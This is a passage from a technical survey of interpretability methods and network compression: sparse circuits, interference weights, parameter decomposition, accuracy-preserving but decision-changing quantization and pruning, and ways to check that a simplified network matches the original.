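Averaging is a poor way to count brackets because the result also depends on the length of the text. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. Two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model makes this mistake. They also caused the opposite mistake by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. Dense models of similar ability also mistook long nested lists for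 flat ones.

This circuit is less tidy than the first. Its 6 main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the simplified account leaves out 59 other channels and neurons. Gao and colleagues examined only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. The researchers also had trouble keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse.

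Gao and colleagues have begun to apply the method to existing dense models. They train a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's hidden values into the other's. In one experiment, they gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark to indicate a single one, then translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

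### Small circuits that work differently from the model

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks, and two of the three sparse models did on the third. But four tests suggested that the circuits did not work the way the full models do.

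In the first test, Drori checked whether pruning would find a circuit for a nonsensical task. The normal task was to continue sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she". In the altered task, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the requested word. The normal task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, but pruning had created behaviour that the model never learned.

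The second test compared attention in the full model and in a circuit for the real pronoun task. One attention head focuses on the name in the full model but spreads its attention evenly over all the words in the circuit. The circuit still works because the values the head averages are large at names and nearly zero elsewhere, but it has lost the step that finds the name.

Third, some nodes changed meaning. One was positive for male names in the full model and negative for female names in the circuit. Another detected questions in the circuit but not in the full model.

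The fourth test used sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", where the next word should be "her". Drori pruned only on sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit could then succeed by using the first person's gender, or by taking the opposite of the second person's. The two rules disagree when both people have the same gender:

| First person | Second person | Use the first person's gender | Use the opposite of the second person's |
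|---|---|---|---|
| Rita | Alex | her | her |
| Rita | Mia | her | him |

The full model was right on 89% of sentences with different genders and 81% of those with the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times with different random settings, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these 77 circuits were wrong on nearly every same-gender sentence, which means they reached the target loss with a rule that the full model doesn't follow.

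The rescaling step that also contributes to self-repair may be part of the problem. If pruning removes most of the other signals, this step enlarges the ones that remain, so a circuit can look strong because competing signals are gone. When Drori fixed the rescaling factors at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. In one model these circuits also did better on the same-gender sentences, but in a smaller model they did worse.

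Gao and colleagues' original method replaced removed nodes with their averages, but Drori used zeros because they usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later wrote that averages might have been more faithful, though with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. One commenter had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits and was surprised by the difference, but called the evidence that nodes behave differently after pruning "very crisp".

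These results don't show that the published quotation circuit is wrong, but neither removing the circuit nor removing everything else can rule that out. Drori's pronoun circuit and the full model may both depend on the nodes that detect names, even though only the full model uses attention to find the name. The bracket circuit has better support because predictions based on it held in the unpruned model. Drori criticizes the pruning method but leaves open whether training with few weights is useful.

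### Explaining weights one at a time

Another way to test these models is to find when each weight matters, without analyzing circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* automates this. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set one weight to 0, run the model on a large sample of text, and collect the passages where its predictions change most. They then give these passages to a language model, which proposes up to 100 short Python functions that each return "true" at the positions where the weight is supposed to matter.

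They check each function by restoring the weight at only some positions. Recovery is the share of the damage that disappears when they restore the weight only where the function is true. Inverse is the share that disappears when they restore it everywhere else. Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410:

| Where the weight is restored | Loss | Share of the damage undone |
|---|---|---|
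| only where the function is true | 2.3401 | recovery = 0.9 |
| everywhere else | 2.3409 | inverse = 0.1 |

A function passes if recovery is at least 75% and inverse is at most 25%. It also has to be false in at least half of all positions, which excludes descriptions that cover almost everything. One weight in Gao and colleagues' model passed with the description "the current token is import or from", which had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%.

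The researchers then tested each weight's best function on new text. This table shows the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliably, over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

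The last column is needed because about one in eight of the dense models' weights seemed to have an explanation at first, but almost none of these explanations proved reliable.

The gap between sparse and dense models has two possible causes. A weight in a dense model may do many unrelated things, as superposition suggests. It may also have too small an effect on its own to measure. Few weights in the dense models had a large effect on the loss, and it is hard to test an explanation of what a weight does when removing it increases the loss by an amount close to the measurement noise.

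Most nonzero weights in the sparse models also failed the strictest test. Some of them may have a clear purpose that the functions could not express, because the functions usually used only one or two neighbouring tokens. The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the sparse models always did better. Even a successful function describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

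The explanations can still add detail that a neuron's overall behaviour doesn't show. In Gao and colleagues' model, one neuron responds mainly to numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. Different weights matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

### Real weights and interference weights

In an ordinary dense model, one can look at connections between features instead of the stored weights. Researchers call these connections virtual weights. To find one, they follow every path between two features, multiply the weights along it, and add up the results. In the invented example, the virtual weight from "a number" to the French detector is

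```
(-0.5 * 1) + (-0.87 * 0) = -0.5
```

The detector doesn't need this connection, which exists only because three features share two hidden values. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic, to distinguish them from the real weights that help the model do its task. They consider two definitions. Under the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and the value it would have in a larger model with enough room for every feature. Under the second, an interference weight is one that doesn't reduce the loss.

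Researchers trained pairs of tiny networks, each with 100 features and 20 hidden values, from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks of a pair, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated example, the two kinds overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. The researchers describe these findings as very preliminary.

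Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Their main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE in capitals, where the model should predict "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight directly connecting "IN" to a possible next token connects it to "utions". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so this connection increases the loss whenever it affects the prediction.

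Training tolerates the connection because it hardly ever matters. The other paths through the model make "utions" so unlikely that raising its score barely changes the probabilities. Turner and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call effectiveness. For a connection of strength w from the current token to a possible next token with probability p, it is

```
½ * w² * p * (1 - p)
```

averaged over all the text, and counted as 0 wherever the first token is absent. With invented numbers, a weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.00001 scores 0.000045 when the first token is present. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.3 scores 0.105, over 2,000 times as much. Effectiveness doesn't reveal whether a weight makes predictions better or worse, so they also measure helpfulness, the average rise in loss when the weight is removed. This takes much more computation, and for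 most kinds of virtual weight they measured it only on samples.

Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, while moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful. A weight's size was a less reliable guide to whether it helped. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful, but for the "IN" feature, the largest weight was interference.

Turner and colleagues then removed virtual weights in order, starting with the least effective. They first had to write out all 331 million, including connections to and from 4,096 features that a separate network had extracted from the model's neurons:

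| Share removed | Rise in loss | Virtual weights left |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 | 182 million |
| 70% | 0.011 | 99 million |
| 85% | 0.070 | 50 million |

Removing the smallest weights first did more damage at every level than removing the least effective first. Removing the least effective 85% still leaves 17 times as many virtual weights as the original model had parameters. Keeping only 1%, which is about as many as the original had parameters, did serious harm. A better test of importance probably wouldn't help much, because nearly half of the sampled weights were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues suspect that the model could look much simpler if described using other features.

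Nobody can delete a single virtual weight from the original model, because the stored weights that produce it also produce many others. Whether to leave one out of a simplified model also depends on what the model is meant to explain. The model without the "utions" weight has a slightly lower loss, but the original does make "utions" a little more likely after "IN". Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. They think safety researchers can probably ignore interference weights for the most part, but they aren't fully convinced.

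### Removing different pieces on each input

A weight that is needed for French may be unnecessary for code. Parameter decomposition takes advantage of this by dividing the weights into pieces and removing only those that the current input doesn't need. The pieces can cut across individual weights, as in this invented matrix:

```
[ 3  1 ]   =   [ 2  2 ]   +   [  1  -1 ]
[ 1  3 ]       [ 2  2 ]       [ -1   1 ]
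```

On the input (1, 1), the full matrix gives (4, 4). The first piece also gives (4, 4) and the second gives (0, 0), so we can remove the second. On (1, -1), the second piece produces the whole output, so we can remove the first. But setting any single weight in the full matrix to 0 would change the output on both inputs.

Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a study published by the interpretability company Goodfire, look for such pieces automatically:

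1. They write every weight matrix as a sum of pieces, each made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. A remainder accounts for any difference from the original matrix.
2. They train a separate network to estimate how important each piece is at each position in the text, from 0 to 1.
3. They multiply each piece by a number between its importance and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays as it is, and a piece with importance 0 can be anywhere from fully removed to fully present.
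4. They adjust the pieces and the importance estimates so that the output stays close to the original model's, while penalizing pieces that are important too often.

The third step distinguishes the method from ordinary pruning, which can discard two pieces together if their effects cancel. Here the output must also stay the same when only one piece is removed. Removing just one of such a pair would change the output, so both count as important. Braun and colleagues can't check every combination, so they try random ones and also use gradient descent to search for the one that does the most damage. A commenter on Drori's post recommended the same kind of search for testing circuits, for the same reason.

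They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 pieces available, only 9,972 were ever noticeably important, and an average of 205 were in use at each position. The loss depended on which pieces stayed on:

| Pieces kept | Loss |
|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 |
| all pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 |
| random partial removal of unimportant pieces | 2.84 |
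| only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

The rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 typically lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 20%. The original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after only 11.8% of its training computation, so the missing parts account for a substantial part of what it learned after that point.

A search for the most damaging combination could still break the decomposition. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Some pieces that the method marks as unnecessary therefore do matter when the combination is chosen to cause damage. Braun and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches would not necessarily be desirable. One reason, given by the commenter on Drori's post, is that an unrestricted search can also break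 a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

Many of the pieces are easy to describe. One responds to the word "it", another to conjunctions such as "and" and "or". Pieces in the attention layers usually span several heads, so someone who studied one head at a time could miss them. The method used no more pieces when up to eight times as many were available, which suggests that it did not create ever narrower pieces just because there was room for them.

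The description is short for any one position but not for the whole model. Each piece contains either 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so the 9,972 pieces together contain between 15 and 38 million, compared with about 28 million weights in the original matrices. The description is still useful because most of these numbers can be ignored at any one position, and the rest come in groups with a recognizable purpose. In a first practical test, Braun and colleagues used their interpretation of the pieces to edit the model's weights by hand, and changed how it predicts emoticons as intended.

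## Where accuracy stays the same and behaviour changes

Rounding or pruning a whole network to save memory can change individual answers while barely changing its test score. The original and simplified networks can differ much more on inputs that the test left out. Similarly, some of the circuits Drori pruned from sparse transformers reached their target loss by using a rule that the full model doesn't follow.

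### What pruned image classifiers forget

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 ImageNet classifiers at each of several levels of pruning, gradually removing small weights during training. For every test image, they compared the most common answer among the 30 pruned networks with that of 30 unpruned ones. They also counted the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy did.

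| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes out of line (of 1,000) | Images with a different answer (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 76.68% | - | - |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

The harm was concentrated. Classes that did worse than average lost more than the others gained.

Chance could account for most of the 30% row, but it can't explain the counts of 637 classes and 5,136 images. The researchers used a 5% significance threshold, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would show a significant change even if pruning had no effect. Rounding weights to 16 bits should change very few answers, yet the group of networks rounded this way differed from the unpruned group on 2,019 images, more than the group with 30% of its weights removed. Many of these differences probably arose because each group was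 a separate set of training runs.

The affected images were already hard for an unpruned network, which classified only 39.8% of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of all images. When 85 people examined a sample, they judged the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images and 9% of the others. They judged that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. Some of the changed answers are therefore for images that have no single right answer.

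### Why gained and lost answers nearly cancel

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models directly with their own compressed copies, which shows what happens to one finished network in a way that comparing groups of separately trained networks can't. The paper defines a flip as an answer that changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Six rounding methods changed accuracy on seven benchmarks by at most about 2 percentage points, but all except one 8-bit method flipped many answers, up to 13.6%. Removing weights or whole layers also caused flips to rise steadily while accuracy hardly changed.

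Dutta and colleagues argue that gains and losses balance because a model's wrong answers are easier to change than its right ones. The balance seems odd otherwise, since on a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer corrects it. Their explanation is based on the margin, which is the gap in probability between the model's top two options. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many subjects, Llama 2 70B's average margin was 0.758 when it was right and only 0.434 when it was wrong.

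With one 4-bit method, the smallest Llama 2 model changed 12.8% of its right answers and 19.9% of its wrong ones. If it had started with 500 of each, it would lose 64 right answers and change about 100 wrong ones. To keep the fall in accuracy within 2 points, at least 44 of those 100 would have to become right, but a random choice among the other three options would correct only about 33. The margin is therefore only part of the explanation, and the runner-up must also be right more often than chance. This is plausible because an unsure model has often narrowed the question down to the right answer and one other.

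The count of flips excludes changes from one wrong answer to another. Including them would raise the MMLU figures by a further 43%. GPT-4 also graded the models' longer replies in conversations, and rated compressed models with many flips significantly worse than the originals.

### Measurements from 2026

Equally accurate networks can in principle disagree far more often than the models did in Dutta and colleagues' tests, as *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) also points out.

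Three other studies measured the changes in newer or widely used networks. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted image classifiers for use in other software. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, rounded language models and gave them multiple-choice tests. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, studied reward models, which score replies so that another system can choose the better one, and language models asked to judge replies. The table shows cases in which accuracy hardly changed:

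| Network and task | Rounded to | Change in accuracy (points) | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, photographs | 8 bits | -0.15 | 4.07% |
| DeiT tiny, photographs | 8 bits | -0.06 | 3.65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, questions about everyday physics | 4 bits | -0.1 | 4.08% |
| Reward model based on Llama 3.2 1B | 4 bits | -0.03 | 3.99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, judging replies | 4 bits | +0.07 | 6.37% |

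Rounding ResNet-50 changed its predictions for about 320 of 7,854 photographs, or 4.07%. It corrected 102 errors and introduced 114, and the rest of the predictions changed from one wrong class to another. In a typical case with a different converter, the original network gave "golden retriever" a probability of 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" 0.12, while the rounded network predicted "cocker spaniel".

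Rane also made 34 conversions that kept the full 32-bit precision, and none of them changed any decisions. The changes therefore came from the rounding. Which decisions changed depended partly on an arbitrary choice, the sample of images the converter uses to set the range of values it rounds to. Two ResNet-50 copies made with different samples disagreed on 3.44% of photographs.

### Small margins and rounding noise

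Shewale and colleagues treat rounding as random noise added to the difference between two scores. If the original margin is m and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the chance that the decision flips is

```
P(flip) = Φ(-m/σ)
```

Here Φ(-z) is the chance that a value drawn from a bell curve lies more than z standard deviations below the mean. It is 31% for a margin of 0.5σ, 16% for σ and 2.3% for 2σ.

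In the reward models tested, between 89% and 100% of flips had margins below 2σ. Larger models are more stable because fewer of their decisions have margins this small. In one family of models, using one 4-bit method, the share was 24.9% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters and 7.0% for the model with 8 billion. The formula predicted too many flips for every reward model, but far too few for one language model acting as a judge (23.6%, when the true figure was 37.6%).

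On other inputs, the number of errors that rounding corrects doesn't always match the number it introduces. The researchers gave the reward models 1,260 maths problems, each with a correct solution and three persuasive wrong ones. In the models below 8 billion parameters, a simple 4-bit rounding turned 146 right choices into wrong ones and only 54 wrong choices into right ones. In a second family of models, a different 4-bit method corrected more choices than it spoiled.

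Small changes in the scores are also more likely to change a reward model's choice when there are many candidates, because the best few often score nearly the same. With 64 candidate solutions per problem, rounding changed the chosen solution on 14.6% to 65.7% of problems, depending on the model and method. The final answer changed on only 2.6% to 9.6% of problems, because many solutions led to the same answer.

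### When counting flips is not enough

A network can also change while its answers stay the same. Qamar and colleagues found that Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B answered "true" to every question on a reading test, before rounding and at every level down to 2 bits. Accuracy stayed at 62.2%, the share of questions whose correct answer was "true", and the agreement rate was 100%. The test could not measure how rounding had affected the models' reading, because their answers never depended on the text.

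Comparing the probabilities a model gives to possible tokens before and after compression can reveal changes in behaviour that leave accuracy the same. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) recommends total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 before rounding and 0.42, 0.38 and 0.20 after it, the total variation is ½ × (0.08 + 0.08), or 0.08.

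Felicio tested 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 language models. The share of positions where the most likely next token changed was usually close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore suggests that the most likely token changed at about 4% of positions.

KL divergence, which researchers report more often, is harder to interpret. The number of changed choices grows roughly with its square root, so reducing the divergence to a quarter only halves the changes. The relationship also depends on the model and the text. At a KL divergence of 0.01, the share of choices that changed ranged from about 1.3% to 5.7%.

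Total variation predicts flips only if both are measured on the same decision. In Qamar and colleagues' physics test, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both had a flip rate of 4.08% under the same 4-bit method, but their total variations were 0.215 and 0.030. The researchers measured total variation on the first token after the question, while the flips depended on the probabilities of the complete answer options.

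### Inputs outside the tested range

These measurements cover only the test inputs, and the a-and-b network shows how much behaviour can change on other inputs. The weights -1.97 and 2.02 in h2 don't quite cancel on equal numbers, so from (20, 20) upward the original network wrongly classifies equal numbers as different. It also classifies some neighbouring numbers as equal, from (28, 27) to (58, 57), but the rounded network makes neither mistake.

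| Range of a and b | Pairs | Pairs on which the networks disagree | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 16 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 to 19 | 400 | 0 | 100% |
| 0 to 49 | 2,500 | 52 | 97.9% |
| 0 to 99 | 10,000 | 111 | 98.9% |

Even a test on all 400 pairs up to 19 would find no difference. The agreement rate is also higher for the range up to 99 than for the range up to 49, because the numbers in most of the added pairs are far apart and easy to tell apart. In the range up to 99, the rounded network and the original agree on 98.9% of all pairs but disagree on 80 of the 100 equal pairs.

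### Errors that grow with repetition

In a recurrent network, a long input can have the same effect as a large number in the a-and-b network, because the same small error recurs at every step. If a unit meant to store a number has a weight of 0.99, it retains 37% of that number after 100 steps. With a weight of 0.9973, it retains 76% after 100 steps and 7% after 1,000. Rounding either weight to 1 makes the memory exact, so the rounded network retains information that the original loses.

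Rounding can also break a unit that keeps a running average of its inputs. Suppose the unit multiplies its old value by 0.95 and adds 0.05 times the new input. If someone rounds 0.95 to 1 but leaves 0.05 unchanged, the unit stops discounting old inputs and adds them up instead of averaging them. When every input is 1, the original unit holds 0.143 after three steps and the rounded one holds 0.15, a difference that is hard to notice. After 100 steps, they hold 0.994 and 5.

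Trained counters fail on long inputs for a related reason. A network that counts open brackets has to add as much for an opening bracket as it subtracts for a closing one. If it adds 1 and subtracts 0.99, the count after 10 opening and 10 closing brackets is 0.1 instead of 0, which a threshold of 0.5 still treats as 0. After 500 of each, the count is 5, which wrongly indicates that some brackets are still open. If the network subtracts 1.01 instead, the count falls below 0 after 496 closing brackets, when four brackets are still open.

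*Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs* (2022) reports both kinds of failure in a test where networks read 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones. The ReLU networks mostly failed at the very end, which indicates that they subtracted too little, though some failed earlier. LSTMs, recurrent networks that use gates to control what they store, mostly failed shortly before the end because they subtracted too much.

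An LSTM's memory is hard to make exact by rounding weights. At each step, the forget gate multiplies the stored value by the output of an S-shaped function, and no finite weight can make that output exactly 1. If the function's input is 5, its output is 0.9933, which keeps only 51% of the value after 100 steps. An input of 10 keeps 99.5%. Describing an LSTM as a perfect counter therefore requires replacing the gate's output, which is a larger change than rounding a weight.

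A linear recurrent network, which has neither gates nor ReLU, can count brackets exactly. A network with a single unit does so only if its recurrent weight is 1 and its weights for opening and closing brackets are equal and opposite. Training doesn't reliably find these exact values. *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023) sets out conditions for exact counting in linear networks and reports that trained ones fail on long sequences.

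### Changed tokens in long answers

A similar problem arises when language models generate text, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. Felicio avoided this by giving both models the same preceding text at every position. If 1% of choices change under those conditions, and the changes are independent, a 500-token reply has a 0.7% chance of coming out identical. A different reply can still reach the same conclusion, but a change is more likely to affect the result of a long calculation. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step maths problems, Dutta and colleagues found that two rounding methods flipped 12% to 30% of the answers.

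Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, can also lose the ability to finish. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes pruned models that reach the correct answer but then repeat themselves and never give it as their final answer.

*Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) separates the effect of pruning from that of rounding. The model in this study has many alternative MLPs, called experts, in each layer. With only a quarter of its experts left and its weights rounded to 2 bits, it reached the 16,384-token limit 44 times on a set of development problems, and each time it was stuck in a loop. Reducing the unpruned model from 4 bits to 2 added no loops, so the pruning was responsible. This doesn't hold for every model, since other researchers have reported loops in unpruned 2-bit models.

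### Single weights that a large model can't lose

Removing a few particular weights can do more damage than removing billions of others. In 2025, Yu and colleagues found individual weights in language models whose removal makes the models' predictions useless, and called them super weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set the published super weights to zero in five models, and performance collapsed in all five.

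In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, and it expresses uncertainty as a number of equally likely options. The damage therefore increased the model's uncertainty from that of a choice among about ten tokens to that of a choice among about 42,000.

Yet the damaged model still answered 60.5% of the questions correctly on a school science test, down from 73.3%. Each question has four possible answers, and the one to which the model gives the highest probability counts as its choice. A model can therefore score a correct answer by giving it a probability of 10^-30 and the others 10^-31, although it would practically never write any of them. The smaller OLMo-1B's score, however, fell from about 61% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

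Super weights mostly sit in the matrices that carry an MLP's output back to the model's running totals, where they produce unusually large values. Subramanian and colleagues found that the same nine weights in OLMo-1B produced the largest values on all 1,000 text samples they tried. Later layers seem to depend on these values whatever the text is about. A test that removes weights at random would probably miss such weights. Removing a million of OLMo-1B's 1.28 billion weights this way would have about a 0.7% chance of hitting any of the nine.

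Size alone doesn't identify these weights either. The researchers removed the largest weights from five other models and saw no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon depends on patterns of extreme values specific to each family of models.

Training these weights alone doesn't repair a model either. When the researchers trained only the largest weights, between 100 and 8,192 of them, both OLMo models fell to the level of guessing on the science test. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices instead raised OLMo-1B's score to 64%. The most important weights are therefore not necessarily the best ones to adjust when retraining a few weights after simplifying a network.

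### Improving a network that adds

Sometimes removing part of a network improves it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and start again from 0 at 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They found that it places the numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. Each possible answer c gets a score of roughly

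```
score(c) = sum over k of  A_k * cos( 2π*k*(a + b - c)/113 )
```

Each k is a frequency, and A_k is the strength of the wave at that frequency. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer, while the waves partly cancel for other values of c. The network relies on only five of the 56 possible frequencies.

To test this, the researchers wrote the network's scores for all 12,769 pairs as a sum of waves and removed some of them. They also replaced or removed parts of the MLP:

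| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| none | 0.00000024 |
| keep only the five key frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| replace 433 of the 512 MLP units with fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| keep only ten directions in the MLP's output | 0.00000012 |
| remove those ten directions | 5.27 |
| remove the connection that bypasses the MLP | 0.00000091 |

The ten directions are a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Removing them raises the network's loss above 4.73, the loss it would get by guessing. Removing all the other frequencies from the scores lowers the loss by 70%.

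This is good evidence that the network uses the waves to add. But the 70% improvement also means that the minor frequencies slightly lowered the probability the original assigned to the right answer. The effect is tiny, since that probability was already about 99.99998%. Still, the reduced version is a different function, just as ARC's hand-built networks differ from the trained ones they outperform. The researchers also removed the minor frequencies from the scores and left the weights unchanged, so the network did not get smaller.

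Earlier in training, the part they removed mattered much more. The network first memorized its training examples and only later began to build the waves. For thousands of training steps, the loss computed from the key frequencies alone fell while the full network's loss on new pairs stayed high. Someone who kept only those frequencies at that stage would have seen an adder forming but missed the memorized answers that still interfered with it.

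The same edit can also seriously harm performance. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) applies it to subtraction. Keeping only the key frequencies gave a loss of about 0.00000005 for addition but 0.71 for subtraction, which typically means a probability of about 49% for the right answer. Several frequencies not counted as key turned out to be necessary once the others were removed.

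### Whether the remainder is noise

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much of this remainder an explanation has to cover. Some argue that it can leave out a great deal, because part of what a network learns reflects accidents of its training sample. A network with spare parameters can also use them to memorize individual examples, and a complete explanation of those weights would be little more than a list of the examples.

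Testing on new data doesn't cleanly separate memorized details from general rules. If many websites repeat an obscure quotation, it will probably appear in both the training text and the test text, and memorizing it will lower the test loss. Researchers should arguably choose a level of precision, state it, and treat any finer detail as noise.

One proposal is to degrade the network before explaining it. Researchers would randomly shift the weights, keeping them near their trained values, until the loss rose to a chosen level, much as Urdshals and colleagues did to estimate λ. This should destroy details that need precise weights but do little to reduce the loss, while general rules survive. An explanation would be complete at that level of loss if it accounted for everything the degraded network still did.

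The opposing argument is that the original network still contains those details, and they can determine the output in rare cases. Average loss is a poor way to find such cases. Suppose a network treats one input in 100,000 specially, and deleting a few weights lowers the probability of the right answer on that input from 99% to 0.7%. The loss on that input rises from 0.01 to about 5, but the average loss rises by only 0.00005. This change matters to someone who needs to rule out a rare failure, though not to someone who wants to know how the network usually adds.

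Part of the disagreement comes from using "noise" to mean either that the remainder doesn't help with the task or that it doesn't affect the answers. The small mismatch between -1.97 and 2.02 in the a-and-b network is noise only in the first sense. The network would be better without it, but it does affect the answers, because it makes the network classify 20 and 20 as different.

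## How to check that the simplified network still matches

The small mismatch between -1.97 and 2.02 is easy to find because the a-and-b network fits on a few lines. In a larger network, finding such differences takes a systematic check. The available checks differ in what they prove and what they cost:

| Check | What a pass proves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | the networks match on the whole list | one run per input |
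| Run a random sample | disagreement is rare among inputs drawn the same way | thousands of runs |
| Search for a disagreement | nothing, but a failure gives a definite example | many runs per starting point |
| Find the largest error around each data point | no larger error exists in the regions searched | seconds to minutes per point |
| Bound the difference over a region | no input in the region changes the output by more than ε | seconds to hours per region |

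### Running every input

Here is y for all sixteen pairs, with the original a-and-b network's value first and the rounded network's second:

| | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 0.00, 0 | 0.99, 1 | 1.98, 2 | 2.97, 3 |
| a = 1 | 1.01, 1 | 0.03, 0 | 1.02, 1 | 2.01, 2 |
| a = 2 | 2.02, 2 | 0.99, 1 | 0.05, 0 | 1.04, 1 |
| a = 3 | 3.03, 3 | 2.00, 2 | 0.97, 1 | 0.08, 0 |

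Both values are on the same side of 0.5 in every cell, which proves that the networks give the same answers for all of these pairs. The check does not cover any other pairs.

A computer can check all 65,536 input pairs for Primozic's adder, or all of the roughly two million binary sequences of up to 20 digits. It can't check every possible image, because there are about 10^1888 possible images of 28 × 28 pixels with 256 grey levels.

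### Random samples

If two networks agree on all of n independent samples, we can say with 95% confidence that they disagree on at most about 3/n of inputs. For 3,000 samples, this limit is 0.1%. The limit is 3/n because two networks that disagree on a share p of inputs have a (1 - p)^n chance of agreeing on every sample, which is about 5% when p = 3/n.

If the two networks disagree on some samples, the Clopper–Pearson method gives a confidence interval for the true disagreement rate. For 3 disagreements in 3,000 samples, the 95% interval is 0.02% to 0.29%.

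The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the samples. The rounded a-and-b network would pass on any sample of pairs from 0 to 19, although it disagrees with the original on some larger pairs. The samples also have to be new, so the limit doesn't hold if someone chose a rounding threshold because it caused no disagreements on these same 3,000 inputs.

### Searching for a disagreement

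Gradient ascent can be used to search directly for inputs on which the two networks disagree. It uses slopes as training does, but to adjust the input while the weights stay fixed. The search starts from an input on which the networks agree and makes small changes that raise the simplified network's score for a different answer relative to its score for the current one. It succeeds if the simplified network's answer changes and the original's does not.

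Searching by following the slopes can find cases that random sampling would practically never hit. Suppose a network has 100 inputs between 0 and 1, and the simplified network's answer differs from the original's only when all of them are above 0.9. An input chosen uniformly at random has a 10^-100 chance of being in that corner. If raising any of the inputs brings the simplified network closer to changing its answer, a search that follows the slopes will raise them all and reach the corner directly.

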